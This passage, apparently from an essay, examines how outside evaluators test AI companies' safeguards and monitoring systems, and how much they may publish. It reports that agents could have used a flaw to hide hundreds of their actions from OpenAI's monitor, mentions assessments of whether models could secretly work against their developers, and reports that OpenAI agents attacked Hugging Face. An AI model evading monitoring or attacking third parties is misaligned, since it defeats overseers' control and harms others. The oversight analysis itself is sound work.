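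Companies can also give selected testers more access than the public gets. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the US AI Safety Institute before and after release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) welcomed the agreement but questioned how much information the companies would provide. A similar arrangement with the British institute had produced mixed results.

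Vetted testers can study a safeguard one layer at a time if the company agrees to switch some layers off. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* notes that both relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models, not the complete services customers use. An outsider who can only send queries can test the complete service but can't see which layer stopped an attack. Someone with all the code and weights could test both the model alone and the complete service.

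The company also decides who is a suitable tester. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators describe possible conflicts of interest and a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. Readers can't repeat the tests, so they have to trust the testers' skill and independence.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even people with query access cannot test some safeguards. For example, OpenAI monitors its AI agents with an internal system that customers never interact with. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent a researcher to examine it at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but had to work under escort and on devices that stayed on the premises.

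The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. No bounty or query-based test could have found this one, so access inside the company clearly has some value. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions. OpenAI said that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Readers can therefore conclude that the system had serious flaws in July, but not that it is sound now. If the code had been released, other analysts could have checked the fixes themselves.

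In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access", and OpenAI also endorsed their editorial independence.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new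 evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. That seems a sensible minimum, because nobody outside can check the work.

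On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It wants evaluators to see that material and report their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

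A separate METR project, which began before these commitments, best indicates what the public may receive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and does not test a defense. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose these redactions, which it could not do at OpenAI in the summer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thinks they were necessary because the details could help other companies speed up.

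METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

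OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo, for example, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Depending on the task, assessors can get source code, saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. Most published defenses come with less material than this, and a few people will be able to study the parts of a safeguard together.

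Critics say OpenAI's new safety program falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow assignments, only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

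*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which are unusually explicit about what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

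Such terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but they don't let anyone else test the defense. MeanSparse's apparent gains on RobustBench disappeared when someone tried a better attack on the public models. If a better attack on OpenAI's monitoring system appears after Apollo's four months are over, OpenAI will decide whether any outsider gets to try it.
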